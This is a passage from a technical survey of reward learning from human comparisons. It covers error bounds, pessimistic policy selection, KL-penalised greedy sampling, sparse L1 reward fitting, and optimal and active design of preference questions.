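For a given error, the number of comparisons in the bound grows like $1/\gamma^2$. Going from $LB = 1$ to $LB = 5$ multiplies that number by about 5.3 million, or by about 875 with the printed constant. Much of this increase comes from the proof, which bounds the noise in each comparison by a constant. The noise actually shrinks along with the curvature when the reward gap is large, because people nearly always choose the better answer. Standard large-sample theory for maximum likelihood gives a mean squared error of at most $d/(\gamma n)$, which reduces the factor from 5.3 million to about 2,300. This smaller factor still assumes that every pair has the largest possible gap.

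*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a version with explicit constants. This version requires the comparisons to be informative about every direction of the weights. With ten weights and gaps of at most 2, it guarantees a root-mean-square error of at most 0.5 with 95% confidence after about 10,700 comparisons. The large-sample formula gives an average error of 0.5 after about 380 comparisons, so the guarantee is probably very cautious. The paper also removes the non-vanishing term for nonlinear rewards if the data set is large enough, the allowed weights are small enough and the comparisons are informative about every parameter.

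The same argument works for trajectories if $x_i$ is the difference in summed features. With $H$ steps, the largest gap is $H$ times larger. The guarantee depends exponentially on this gap, so it quickly becomes useless as trajectories get longer.

### Full rankings and split pairs

People can also rank several answers at once. The labellers for InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI released in 2022, did this, and OpenAI split each ranking of $K$ answers into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs before fitting the reward. Zhu and colleagues compare this with fitting the whole ranking under the Plackett–Luce model, in which a person picks the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on. If $r_1, \dots, r_K$ are the rewards in ranked order, the probability of the ranking is

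$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_k}}{e^{r_k} + e^{r_{k+1}} + \dots + e^{r_K}} .$$

With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry model. With more than two, each pair taken alone still follows Bradley–Terry, so if we split the comparisons into pairs, the fitted weights approach the right ones as the data grows.

The pairs from one ranking are not independent, however. If someone ranks A above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. A ranking of nine answers splits into 36 pairs, which could carry 36 bits if they were separate comparisons, but the ranking carries at most 18.5 bits. The full-ranking estimate uses the correct likelihood, so it has a smaller error than the pairwise estimate in large samples. It also had a smaller error in simulations with 10 to 500 rankings and three weights, and the advantage was larger for nine answers than for four. The finite-sample bounds are weaker for the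 full ranking, with an extra factor of $K^4$, but the researchers think their analysis is loose there.

Splitting also causes a problem for Bayesian analysis, because a posterior computed as if the 36 pairs were independent evidence will be too narrow, even if its peak is in a reasonable place.

### Computing the best fit

The bounds so far assume that the fitted weights exactly minimise the loss. Nika and colleagues analyse gradient descent that moves the weights to the nearest allowed point whenever a step takes them outside the allowed set. After $t$ steps, the squared distance to the best fit, measured in the data norm, is at most proportional to $(1-1/n)^t$. With 1,000 comparisons, reducing this bound a hundredfold takes about 4,600 steps.

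The proof relies on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared length of the gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of the excess loss. A loss can satisfy this condition and still have flat directions, so the proof doesn't need a unique minimum. Gradient descent finds a best fit to the recorded choices, but extra steps don't bring the fitted reward closer to the true reward than the data allow.

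Their paper mainly compares reward learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to the comparisons without a separate reward function. If we ignore coverage and the reward lost by staying close to the original policy, the error of reward learning shrinks like $\sqrt{d_R/n}$, where $d_R$ is the number of reward weights. The error of DPO shrinks like $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ with $d_P$ policy weights and the best setting of its penalty. Reward learning therefore does better if the reward has fewer weights than the policy. It also converges faster in these bounds, because each DPO step multiplies the bound on the optimisation error by $1-\beta/n$, and the penalty strength $\beta$ is usually well below 1.

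### Four actions and one unlucky comparison

Suppose there is one prompt and four possible actions. The true weights are $-1$ for the first feature and $0.1$ for the second. (The original example has a third feature, which is 0 for every action and is there only so that the weights sum to zero.) Of the $n$ comparisons, $n-1$ are between $a_1$ and $a_2$, and one is between $a_2$ and $a_3$. None includes $a_4$, the best action.

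| Action | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if $a_2$ beats $a_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ give information only about the second weight, and with enough of them the fit estimates it accurately. The first weight depends on the single comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$. Although $a_3$ is better, $a_2$ wins with probability $\sigma(-1)$, or 27%. If $a_2$ wins, the loss keeps falling as the first weight grows, so the fit raises that weight to about 1.36, where the weight vector reaches its maximum allowed length. The greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest fitted reward, then chooses $a_1$ and receives 1.0 less reward than it would from $a_4$.

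This is still a good fit in the data norm. The first weight is wrong by 2.36, but only one of the $n$ comparisons depends on it, so it contributes an error of 0.11 for 500 comparisons and 0.01 for 50,000. More comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ keep improving the fit but don't help the policy.

Zhu and colleagues state that the greedy policy loses at least 0.1 on average for every $n$ above 1. Their written proof covers only $n$ above 500, but a direct calculation of the fit gives an average loss of at least 0.26 for every $n$ above 1. This is consistent with the policy guarantee of Nika and colleagues, which multiplies the estimation error by a factor for the direction the data cover worst. Here that factor grows like $\sqrt n$ and cancels the improvement from more data.

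A prior on the weights doesn't fix the problem. With a standard normal prior, one win for $a_2$ gives a MAP estimate of 0.40 for the first weight and a posterior mean of 0.41. Both are positive, so the greedy policy still prefers $a_1$ to $a_4$. If the true weights were drawn from that prior, this would be the right choice, because maximising the posterior mean reward gives the highest reward on average over the prior. In the example, however, the true reward is fixed. A guarantee that holds for every possible true reward requires a more cautious rule.

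### Pessimism

The cautious rule judges each policy by the lowest value it has under any reward that the data still allow. Zhu and colleagues first compute the maximum likelihood estimate. They then keep all weights within a distance $f$ of it in the data norm, where $f$ is the right-hand side of the error bound, so the true weights are in this set with probability at least $1-\delta$. Leaving aside the limits on the weights, the lowest value of a policy $\pi$ over the set has a closed form:

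$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat w^\top u(\pi) - f\,\big\lVert (\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\, u(\pi)\big\rVert, \qquad u(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\phi(s,\pi(s))\big] - v .$$

The vector $u(\pi)$ is the average feature vector of the policy's answers minus a fixed reference vector $v$. The algorithm returns the policy with the highest $\hat J$.

The second term is a penalty for poor coverage. If $u(\pi)$ has length 1 and a share $q$ of the comparisons give information about its direction, the norm is roughly $1/\sqrt q$. Since $f$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, the penalty shrinks like $1/\sqrt{nq}$, so it depends on the number of relevant comparisons, $nq$, rather than the total.

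With $v=0$ in the four-action example, the norm is close to 1 for $a_4$ and about $\sqrt n$ for $a_1$ and $a_2$. The penalty therefore shrinks as the data grow for $a_4$, but not for $a_1$ and $a_2$. Whenever the true weights are in the set, the pessimistic values of $a_1$ and $a_2$ are at most −0.9 and −1. The algorithm then chooses $a_3$ or $a_4$ and loses at most 0.1. It settles on $a_4$ once its penalty drops below 0.1. With the constants of Chen and colleagues and 95% confidence, this would take about 80,000 comparisons. In simulations of the example with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeated 100 times for each size, the pessimistic policy's loss already shrank, while the greedy policy's did not.

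The general guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss compared with the best policy $\pi^*$ is at most

$$2f\,\big\lVert(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\,u(\pi^*)\big\rVert .$$

The proof assumes that the true weights are in the set. The chosen policy's true value is then at least its pessimistic value, which is at least the pessimistic value of $\pi^*$. The loss is therefore at most the difference between the true and pessimistic values of $\pi^*$. The same argument works with any other policy in place of $\pi^*$, so the algorithm does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well.

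Theorists call this requirement single-policy coverage. A greedy policy generally needs all-policy coverage, which means enough data on every action it might choose. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a poor action with very few samples can look best by chance, even if a good action has many. For reward functions without fixed features, the connectivity of the comparisons plays a similar role to coverage.

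In a Bayesian version of pessimism, a policy's score is a low quantile of its value under the posterior. For a linear reward with a Gaussian posterior, this quantile is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, which has the same form as $\hat J$.

### Why the reference vector matters

Suppose $a_0$ has features (1, 1) and $a_1$ has features (1, 0), and people compare only these two. The feature difference is (0, 1), so the comparisons give no information about the first weight. With $v=0$, the norm for $a_0$ is about 10 at $\lambda=0.01$ and about 100 at $\lambda=0.0001$, and the guarantee becomes worthless as $\lambda$ approaches zero. But the first weight adds the same amount to both rewards, so it cannot affect the choice between $a_0$ and $a_1$. With $v=(1,0)$, the norm is at most 1.

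Subtracting $v$ doesn't change the true ranking of policies, but it can change their penalties. A bad choice of $v$ penalises policies for uncertainty about a constant that can never be determined from comparisons. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data.

### How much pessimism can achieve

They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. If $n is large enough and the norm for the best policy is at most $\Lambda$, every algorithm loses at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on some problem. The proof uses $d/3$ prompts with three answers each. Most comparisons are between the second and third answers, and only a fraction $2/\Lambda^2$ are between the first and third. The first answer is either slightly better or slightly worse than the second, but the difference is too small to tell which from so few comparisons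 involving the first answer.

This matches the upper bound in $d$, $n$ and coverage. But the hard problems all have weights of length at most 1, so the result doesn't show that the exponential dependence on $LB$ is unavoidable.

Implementing pessimism is harder than proving its guarantee. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) points out that running a pessimistic algorithm requires knowing the size of the estimation error and the coverage of every policy the algorithm considers. Zhu and colleagues say their algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural reward, and they refer to heuristic substitutes.

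Pessimism can also discard too much information. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) studies a system that picks one answer from a pool of candidates and scores each answer separately by its lowest reward under any reward function that fits the data. In one of its examples, each of the two answers gets a reward of 0 under some function that fits, so the pessimistic reward is 0 for both and doesn't help in choosing between them. Zhu and colleagues' algorithm evaluates a whole policy under one reward function at a time, which preserves more of the information in the data, but it can still treat two options as equally bad when the set of plausible rewards is wide.

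### When a penalty replaces pessimism

In language-model training, the policy usually maximises the fitted reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_0$, the model before this stage of training:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(q,y)\big] - \frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0) .$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy's answer probabilities are from the old policy's. A larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty on this divergence. Zhu and colleagues think their theory justifies such penalties, which keep the policy near answers that the data cover.

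Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, go further and prove that with this objective, no pessimism is necessary. They fit the reward by ordinary maximum likelihood and use the policy that is optimal for it. This policy has the form

$$\pi(y \mid q) \propto \pi_0(y \mid q)\, e^{\eta\, r(q,y)} .$$

If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, each answer's probability under the penalised policy is between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^{\eta}$ times its probability under $\pi_0$, even if the fitted reward is badly wrong. A data set that covers $\pi_0$ therefore covers every policy the method could return, to within a factor that depends only on $\eta$. Without the penalty, the greedy policy may put all its probability on an answer that is very unlikely under $\pi_0$.

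For an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in the penalised objective, they require

$$n \ge 6\eta\, e^{2\eta+1}\, C_0\, \frac{\log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

comparisons, where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The coefficient $C_0$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi_0$ would produce a pair of answers and how often that pair occurs in the data, treating the two positions separately. It is 1 if the pairs come from $\pi_0$ in the right proportions. The error shrinks like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$ because the penalised objective is curved around its optimum, so a small error in the reward causes a loss proportional to its square.

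Coverage is still necessary with the penalty. In the four-action example, with $\eta=1$ and a reference policy that chooses all four actions equally often, no comparison includes $a_4$, so $C_0$ is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply. If $a_2$ wins its comparison with $a_3$, the loss in the penalised objective approaches 0.60 as $n$ grows. If the pairs came from the reference policy, each kind of comparison would make up a fixed share of the data, and even the greedy policy without a penalty would eventually choose $a_4$.

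The two theorems also compare the learned policy with different targets. Zhu and colleagues use the best possible policy, which always chooses $a_4$. In the penalised version, the target policy chooses $a_4$ only 38% of the time, because the penalty keeps it near the reference policy. This target is easier to get close to, but its quality depends on the reference policy and $\eta$.

The theoretical guarantee for greedy sampling gets much worse as the penalty weakens, because the factor $6\eta e^{2\eta+1}$ grows from about 120 at $\eta=1$ to 1.8 million at $\eta=5$. Wu and colleagues' experiments don't test this, since they use $\eta=1$ throughout and collect new comparisons during training. In those simulations, with six possible answers, greedy sampling did almost as well as methods that deliberately explore uncertain answers.

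### Where the theory stands in 2026

Pessimism can avoid the exponential factor. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) study a pessimistic algorithm for a finite number of prompts and answers in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*. Its error grows only linearly with $\eta$ and shrinks like $1/n$ when the penalty is strong relative to the amount of data, and shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ when the penalty is weak. In both cases the data need to cover only the optimal policy, and matching lower bounds show that the rates are nearly the best possible. However, the learner observes noisy rewards directly instead of comparisons.

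*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) describes the same trade-off in earlier work, where methods without pessimism either need coverage of all policies or have guarantees that worsen exponentially with $\eta$. This leaves open whether greedy methods really fail or whether researchers have yet to find better proofs for them.

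*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) shows that this failure can occur with observed rewards. In its example, a single decision has a very large number of possible actions, most of which the reference policy rarely takes. Some of these rare actions look excellent by chance, and if the penalty is weak enough, the greedy policy puts much of its probability on them. It can then lose a constant fraction of the achievable reward, even though the data come from the reference policy and cover the optimum well. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, this happens once $\eta$ exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of samples. The pessimistic method avoids this failure. Liu notes that the result concerns observed rewards, so it doesn't settle the question for comparisons.

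No method can supply information missing from a fixed data set. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that any method that learns from comparisons of the initial policy's answers has a worst-case error at least proportional to the coverage coefficient divided by $n$, once $n$ is large enough. In the paper's hardest examples, this coefficient grows exponentially with the distance between the initial policy's weights and the target's.

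Kim and colleagues analyse a version of DPO that repeatedly updates the policy and collects comparisons of its new answers, instead of relying on a fixed data set. Each update brings the policy closer to the target, so its next answers cover the target better and the comparisons become more informative. If every batch is large enough given the initial coverage, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

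## Learning from few comparisons: sparse weights and well-chosen questions

Collecting comparisons in rounds improves coverage, but each comparison still takes human time and gives at most one bit of information. Two ways to learn from fewer comparisons are to assume that most features don't affect the reward and to choose carefully which pairs people compare.

### What sparsity can save

For rewards with $k$ non-zero weights out of $d$, Yao and colleagues prove an error rate of $(k/n)\log(d/k)$ instead of $d/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons and the error is measured in the squared data norm. With $k=10$ and $d=1{,}000$, the same accuracy takes about 22 times fewer comparisons, ignoring constants.

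If we knew which ten features matter, we would need 100 times fewer comparisons. The logarithm accounts for the extra comparisons needed to find them. There are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to choose ten features out of 1,000. Singling out one takes about 78 bits, so it takes at least 78 comparisons.

The most direct method computes a maximum likelihood estimate for every set of $k$ features and keeps the best. Yao and colleagues prove that it achieves the optimal rate, but they use it only as a benchmark. At a billion fits per second, it would take about eight million years on the example above.

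### The L1 penalty

A convex penalty can replace this search:

$$\hat w = \arg\min_{\lVert w\rVert \le B} \Big[ \tfrac1n L(w) + \beta \sum_{j=1}^d |w_j| \Big].$$

The sum of absolute values, called the L1 norm, has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from $-1$ to $1$. A weight therefore stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero lowers the average loss at a rate above $\beta$. The squared penalty is flat at zero, so it shrinks weights but almost never makes them exactly zero.

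We can add $|w|$ as a penalty to the total loss in the earlier example, where one answer cites a source and the other doesn't. If the answer with the source wins two comparisons and loses one, the total loss before the penalty has a slope of −0.5 at $w=0$. This is too shallow to overcome the penalty's slope of 1, so the estimate is exactly 0. If that answer wins all three, the slope is −1.5 and the estimate is 0.69.

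Yao and colleagues prove two bounds for this estimator. Without further conditions on the pairs, the squared error is at most proportional to $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, so four times as many comparisons only halve the bound. The faster rate is $k\log d/n$, which is close to the optimum. It requires a restricted eigenvalue condition,

$$\lVert v\rVert_\Sigma^2 \ge \tfrac12 \lVert v\rVert^2 ,$$

for every vector $v$ that is concentrated on at most $k$ weights, in the sense that the absolute values of its other entries add up to at most three times as much. In other words, an error in a few weights must show up in the reward gaps of the compared pairs. The condition fails for features that always differ together, like source and length in the earlier example, and the L1 penalty doesn't settle how to divide the reward between them.

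The condition implies that the average squared difference in every feature is at least one half, so with 1,000 features, some vectors of feature differences must have length at least 22. Yao and colleagues treat this length as a constant, but the factor in their bound grows exponentially with the length times the limit $B$ on the weights. With many features, the guarantee is therefore weak unless the weights are very small.

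### A sparse peak in a posterior that is not sparse

The L1 penalty also has a Bayesian interpretation. A Laplace prior gives each weight a density proportional to $e^{-|w_j|/b}$, which peaks sharply at zero. The prior's negative logarithm adds $\sum_j |w_j|/b$ to the total loss, so the MAP estimate is an L1-penalised fit. The posterior is still log-concave.

Only the posterior's peak, the MAP estimate, is sparse. For two wins, one loss and $b=1$, the MAP estimate is exactly 0, but the posterior is a continuous density and gives the value 0 no probability. The posterior mean is 0.33, and the probability that $w$ is positive is 65%. With many weights, all of them are non-zero in every posterior sample. A zero in the MAP estimate therefore means that the evidence was too weak to move the peak, and isn't evidence that the feature is irrelevant.

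The Laplace approximation doesn't work at such a peak because the density has a kink there, so its curvature is undefined. A prior that puts positive probability on weights being exactly zero would give a posterior with exact zeros, but it would also require searching over sets of features again.

The penalty that Yao and colleagues recommend isn't a fixed prior either. They set $\beta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, and a search over sample sizes from 10 to 100,000 supported this choice. When the loss is summed over all comparisons, the penalty's weight is $n\beta$, which grows like $\sqrt n$. The corresponding prior therefore narrows as the data set grows, whereas a prior belief would not depend on the number of comparisons.

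### Experiments with sparse rewards

In simulations with 100 features, the L1-penalised fit beat plain maximum likelihood, and the advantage was larger when fewer weights were non-zero or comparisons were scarce.

Yao and colleagues also trained reward models on two sets of real preference data. In one experiment, they froze the language model Llama-3.2-1B and fitted only the last layer, which has 2,048 weights. The penalty improved accuracy on unseen pairs by at least 3%, with $\beta$ set by a formula instead of tuning. On one data set, the fit used about 92 of the weights after 800 comparisons and about 154 after 3,200, so the reward may depend slightly on many features instead of on a small fixed set. The experiments do not include a tuned squared penalty, so some of the gain may come from shrinking the weights and not from sparsity.

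When they trained all the layers, the gains were 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points across three models and both data sets. These figures are for the best of 13 penalty strengths, so they probably overstate the method's benefit. The fitting problem is also no longer convex when all the layers are trained, and the theorems don't apply.

### Choosing questions by optimal design

Sparsity makes better use of whatever comparisons exist. Optimal design, an older branch of statistics, decides which comparisons to collect. Suppose there are $m$ candidate questions, each a pair of answers with feature difference $z_i$, and we ask question $i$ a share $\pi_i$ of the time. The expected Hessian of the loss at the true weights, also called the information matrix, is

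$$n\sum_{i=1}^m \pi_i\, s_i\, z_i z_i^\top, \qquad s_i = \sigma(w^{*\top}z_i)\big(1-\sigma(w^{*\top}z_i)\big).$$

In large samples, the weights that remain plausible form an ellipsoid whose volume is inversely proportional to the square root of this matrix's determinant. A good design therefore makes the determinant large.

The factors $s_i$ depend on the weights we are trying to learn. If the reward gaps are bounded, however, every $s_i$ is at least some $\gamma > 0$. Replacing them all by $\gamma$ leaves a problem we can solve before anyone has answered a question:

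$$\max_{\pi}\ \log\det V_\pi, \qquad V_\pi = \sum_{i=1}^m \pi_i z_i z_i^\top, \quad \pi_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \pi_i = 1 .$$

Maximising a concave function over such a set is a convex problem. The log-determinant is concave because its second derivative at $V$ in the direction of any symmetric matrix $M$ is $-\mathrm{tr}(V^{-1}MV^{-1}M)$, which is never positive.

By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, the solution also minimises the largest variance of the estimated gap across the candidate questions. The derivative of $\log\det V_\pi$ with respect to $\pi_i$ is $z_i^\top V_\pi^{-1} z_i$, which is proportional to this variance for question $i$. The average of these values, weighted by $\pi$, is always $d$, so the largest is at least $d$. At the optimum no value can exceed $d$, because asking that question more often would then raise the determinant. The largest value is therefore exactly $d$, the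 lowest possible.

In the earlier example with four actions, the greedy policy kept failing however many comparisons it had, because only one of them gave information about the first weight. The optimal design compares $a_1$ with $a_3$ half the time and $a_2$ with $a_4$ the other half. The feature differences are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, so every answer gives information about both weights. By the usual large-sample formula, about 2,000 comparisons give the greedy policy a 98% chance of choosing the best action, $a_4$.

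### How well the design works

In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) extend the theorem from pairs to lists of $K$ answers that a person ranks. Their method, called Dope, computes the design, asks questions in the proportions it gives and fits the weights by maximum likelihood. They assume that people rank according to the Plackett–Luce model and that the weight vector and feature vectors have length at most 1.

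With probability at least $1-\delta$, the squared error of the fitted gaps, summed over the pairs in a list, is then at most proportional to

$$\frac{K^6\big(d^2 + d\log(1/\delta)\big)}{n}$$

for every list. The number of candidate questions doesn't appear in the bound. It does matter if we choose questions uniformly at random. Suppose 999 questions have the same feature difference and only one gives information about a further feature. Random selection asks that question once in a thousand rounds, whereas the optimal design asks it half the time.

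A second guarantee bounds the expected number of answer pairs ranked in the wrong order. A pair with reward gap $\Delta$ adds at most $\exp\big(d - \Delta^2 n/(CK^4d)\big)$ to this number, where $C$ is an unspecified constant. The bound is useful only once $n$ exceeds $CK^4d^2/\Delta^2$. For pairs of answers with 36 features and a gap of 0.5, this threshold is about 83,000 times $C$.

The experiments needed far fewer rounds. Mukherjee and colleagues compared Dope with random selection, clustering, a simpler design and an earlier active method:

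| Questions | Features | Rounds for best other method | Rounds for Dope to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 artificial, 4 answers each | 36 | 100 | 60 |
| 2,000 from the Nectar data set, 5 answers each | 100 | 500 | 150 |
| 2,000 from an Anthropic data set, 2 answers each | 36 | 1,000 | 300 |

The last two rows use real questions and answers, but the rankings are simulated. The researchers fitted a Plackett–Luce model to the recorded preferences and drew new rankings from it, so the assumed model was correct by construction. They leave training actual language-model reward models to future work.

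With pairs, optimal design needs at least as many different questions as there are weights, because otherwise the determinant is zero. The L1 penalty doesn't have this requirement. In the frozen-model experiment, it helped when 2,048 weights were learned from 800 comparisons.

### Expected information gain

A design computed in advance cannot react to the answers. The Bayesian alternative updates the posterior after each answer and then asks the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the expected fall in the entropy of the posterior. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no event with probability $p$, it is

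$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Let $p_w = \sigma(w^\top z)$ be the probability that a person with weights $w$ chooses the first option, and $\bar p$ its average over the posterior. The information gain is

$$I = h(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[h(p_w)\big].$$

The first term is our uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew the weights, because people are inconsistent. A useful question has an answer that we cannot predict but the person can give confidently.

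If every plausible reward predicts a 50:50 choice, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. If half the plausible rewards predict 90:10 and the other half 10:90, the first term is still 1 bit but the second is only 0.47, so the gain is 0.53 bits. The answer moves the odds between the two halves from 50:50 to 90:10 in favour of the half that gave that answer a 90% chance.

If the posterior is approximately Gaussian, this rule and optimal design lead to nearly the same questions. The entropy of a Gaussian falls as the log-determinant of its inverse covariance rises. One more answer raises that log-determinant by about $\log(1+s\,z^\top C z)$, where $C$ is the posterior covariance and $s$ is the curvature of the logistic loss at the expected gap. The best question therefore has a gap that is uncertain but probably small enough that the answer isn't obvious.

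Choosing questions in this way doesn't distort the posterior. The choice depends only on earlier answers, so Bayes' rule needs no correction for it.

### Robots that choose their questions

The Bayesian approach to choosing comparisons of robot behaviour began with a simpler rule. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) built a system that constructed pairs of driving trajectories in traffic and asked people which they preferred. The reward was linear, and the distribution over its weights was log-concave. The system asked the question expected to remove the most volume, meaning the most probability from the distribution before it is rescaled to add up to 1. In the driving simulations, it converged faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't construct their own trajectories.

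Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in this rule. When a question has two options, the volume removed depends only on the average prediction $\bar p$. The rule therefore takes account of our uncertainty about the answer but ignores the person's. The table gives the volume removed by whichever answer removes less:

| Predicted chance of choosing the first option | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
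|---|---|---|
| 50% under every reward | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% under half the rewards, 10% under the rest | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 99% under half the rewards, 1% under the rest | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 90% under every reward | 0.10 | 0 |

In the first row, either answer halves the probability of every reward, and rescaling restores the original distribution. Showing a person the same trajectory twice therefore gets the highest possible score. Bıyık and colleagues argue that the rule had worked in practice only because the search for the best question usually stopped at a local optimum, which could be more informative than the global one. Even then, the questions could be very hard to answer. For example, a question about how fast a robot arm should move might offer a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second.

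In four simulated tasks with 100 simulated users each, learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal, and users gave fewer wrong answers, especially early on. In a study with real people, 15 participants judged simulated driving and ball-tossing, and 12 judged a Fetch robot. Each answered 15 questions from each method per task without knowing which method had produced them. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. They also preferred the behaviour from the reward learned with information gain in the two simulated tasks.

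Another way to deal with hard questions is to offer an "about equal" option. With the setting Bıyık and colleagues used in simulations, a person chooses this option 46% of the time when the two rewards are equal, and each trajectory 27% of the time. Adding the option improved volume removal, because identical trajectories no longer got the highest score, but information gain still performed better.

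Later work applied active questioning to home robots and lower-body exoskeletons, as Bıyık (2022) describes in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, by Biyik, Huynh and colleagues, extended the method to rewards that are not linear in fixed features. With neural reward models, even computing a posterior is difficult.

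### Choosing many questions

Choosing the best question at each step may not produce the best series of questions, because the value of each question depends on what the others reveal. For example, two nearly identical questions are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. There are about $2.7\times10^{50}$ ways to choose ten questions from 500,000 candidates. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, note that finding the optimal adaptive sequence is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for the general case.

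Greedy selection adds one question at a time, always the one that contributes most given those already chosen. With $k$ questions, it achieves at least $1-1/e$, or 63%, of the value of the best set of $k$ questions if the objective is submodular, meaning that a question never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one contained in it. To see why, let $F^*$ be the value of the best set and $F$ the value of the current set. Adding all $k$ questions of the best set would close the gap $F^*-F$, so at least one of them closes at least $1/k$ of it. Each greedy step therefore multiplies the gap by at most $1-1/k$, which gives the 63% bound after $k$ steps. After $k\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ steps, the greedy set has at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the best value, so reaching 90% takes at most about $2.3k$ questions.

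If people's answers are independent given the weights, information gain is submodular for questions fixed in advance. Bıyık and colleagues base their guarantee on this. But a learner that sees each answer before choosing the next question can do better than any fixed list. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, define a stronger property under which the greedy method is competitive with the best adaptive strategy. Myers and colleagues point out that volume removal has this property but information gain doesn't, so greedy information gain can fall well short of the best adaptive strategy in contrived cases. They still prefer information gain because volume removal does far worse in practice when answers are noisy.

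An early answer can make a later question more informative. Suppose a passenger cares about either speed or comfort, with equal probability, and may want more or less of it. A question about speed gets a definite answer if speed matters and a random one if it doesn't, so it gives 0.5 bits of information, as does a question about comfort. A third question, which identifies the feature that matters with 89% reliability, also gives 0.5 bits. Once the passenger has answered it, a follow-up question about the identified feature gives 0.89 bits.

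This also affects when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost from each question's information gain and stop when no remaining question's gain exceeds its cost. They prove that this is optimal, but their proof treats the later questions as fixed in advance. If each question costs 0.6 bits in the example, the rule stops immediately, although two questions would together gain 1.39 bits at a total cost of 1.2 bits.

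### Batches

Computing the best next question can also keep the user waiting too long. In the simulations in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018), it took 79 to 189 seconds, depending on the task. Choosing ten questions at a time from 500,000 prepared candidates reduced this to 4 to 6 seconds per question. Part of the speedup comes from using prepared candidates, since the slower method searched a continuous space of trajectories.

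Taking the ten highest-scoring questions gives a batch of near-duplicates. Bıyık and Sadigh's best method starts with the 200 highest-scoring questions, repeatedly finds the two with the most similar feature differences and drops the less informative one, until ten remain. On a simulated linear system, it needed more questions than one-at-a-time selection but fewer than random selection. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker, because the proof assumes that nine of the ten questions are useless. Under that guarantee, the method could need up to 23 times as many questions as the best adaptive strategy to remove 90% as much volume.

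A further test of the method had ten people answer 150 questions in each of two tasks. About 70 answers were enough to learn sensible driving, and about 100 to learn to toss a ball into the preferred basket.

*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) obtained its best results with determinantal point processes, which choose a set of questions with probability proportional to the determinant of the matrix of similarities between them. As in optimal design, the determinant is large when the questions point in different directions, so near-duplicates rarely appear together.

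### Information that matters for the policy

More information about the weights doesn't always lead to a better policy. In the four-action example, once the first weight is clearly negative, the best action depends only on the sign of the second weight. Lindner (2023), in *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore argues for choosing questions that help find a good policy, instead of reducing the error of the reward everywhere. His algorithm, Information Directed Reward Learning, does this with any Bayesian reward model, and it significantly outperformed earlier methods in simulated driving and robot control.

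## Treating each comparison as a linear constraint

Most of the methods so far need a formula for how often people choose the worse option. If we assume that they never do, each comparison becomes a linear inequality, $w^\top x_i \ge 0$, where $x_i$ is again the features of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one. The inequality removes a half-space of weight vectors, namely all those that give the rejected option more reward. After $n$ comparisons, the remaining weights are

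$$P = \{\, w : w^\top x_i \ge 0 \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,n, \quad -1 \le w_j \le 1 \text{ for all } j \,\}.$$

This set is a polyhedron, a convex region with flat faces. The limits on the weights keep it bounded. Without them, any positive multiple of a weight vector that satisfies the comparisons would also satisfy them.

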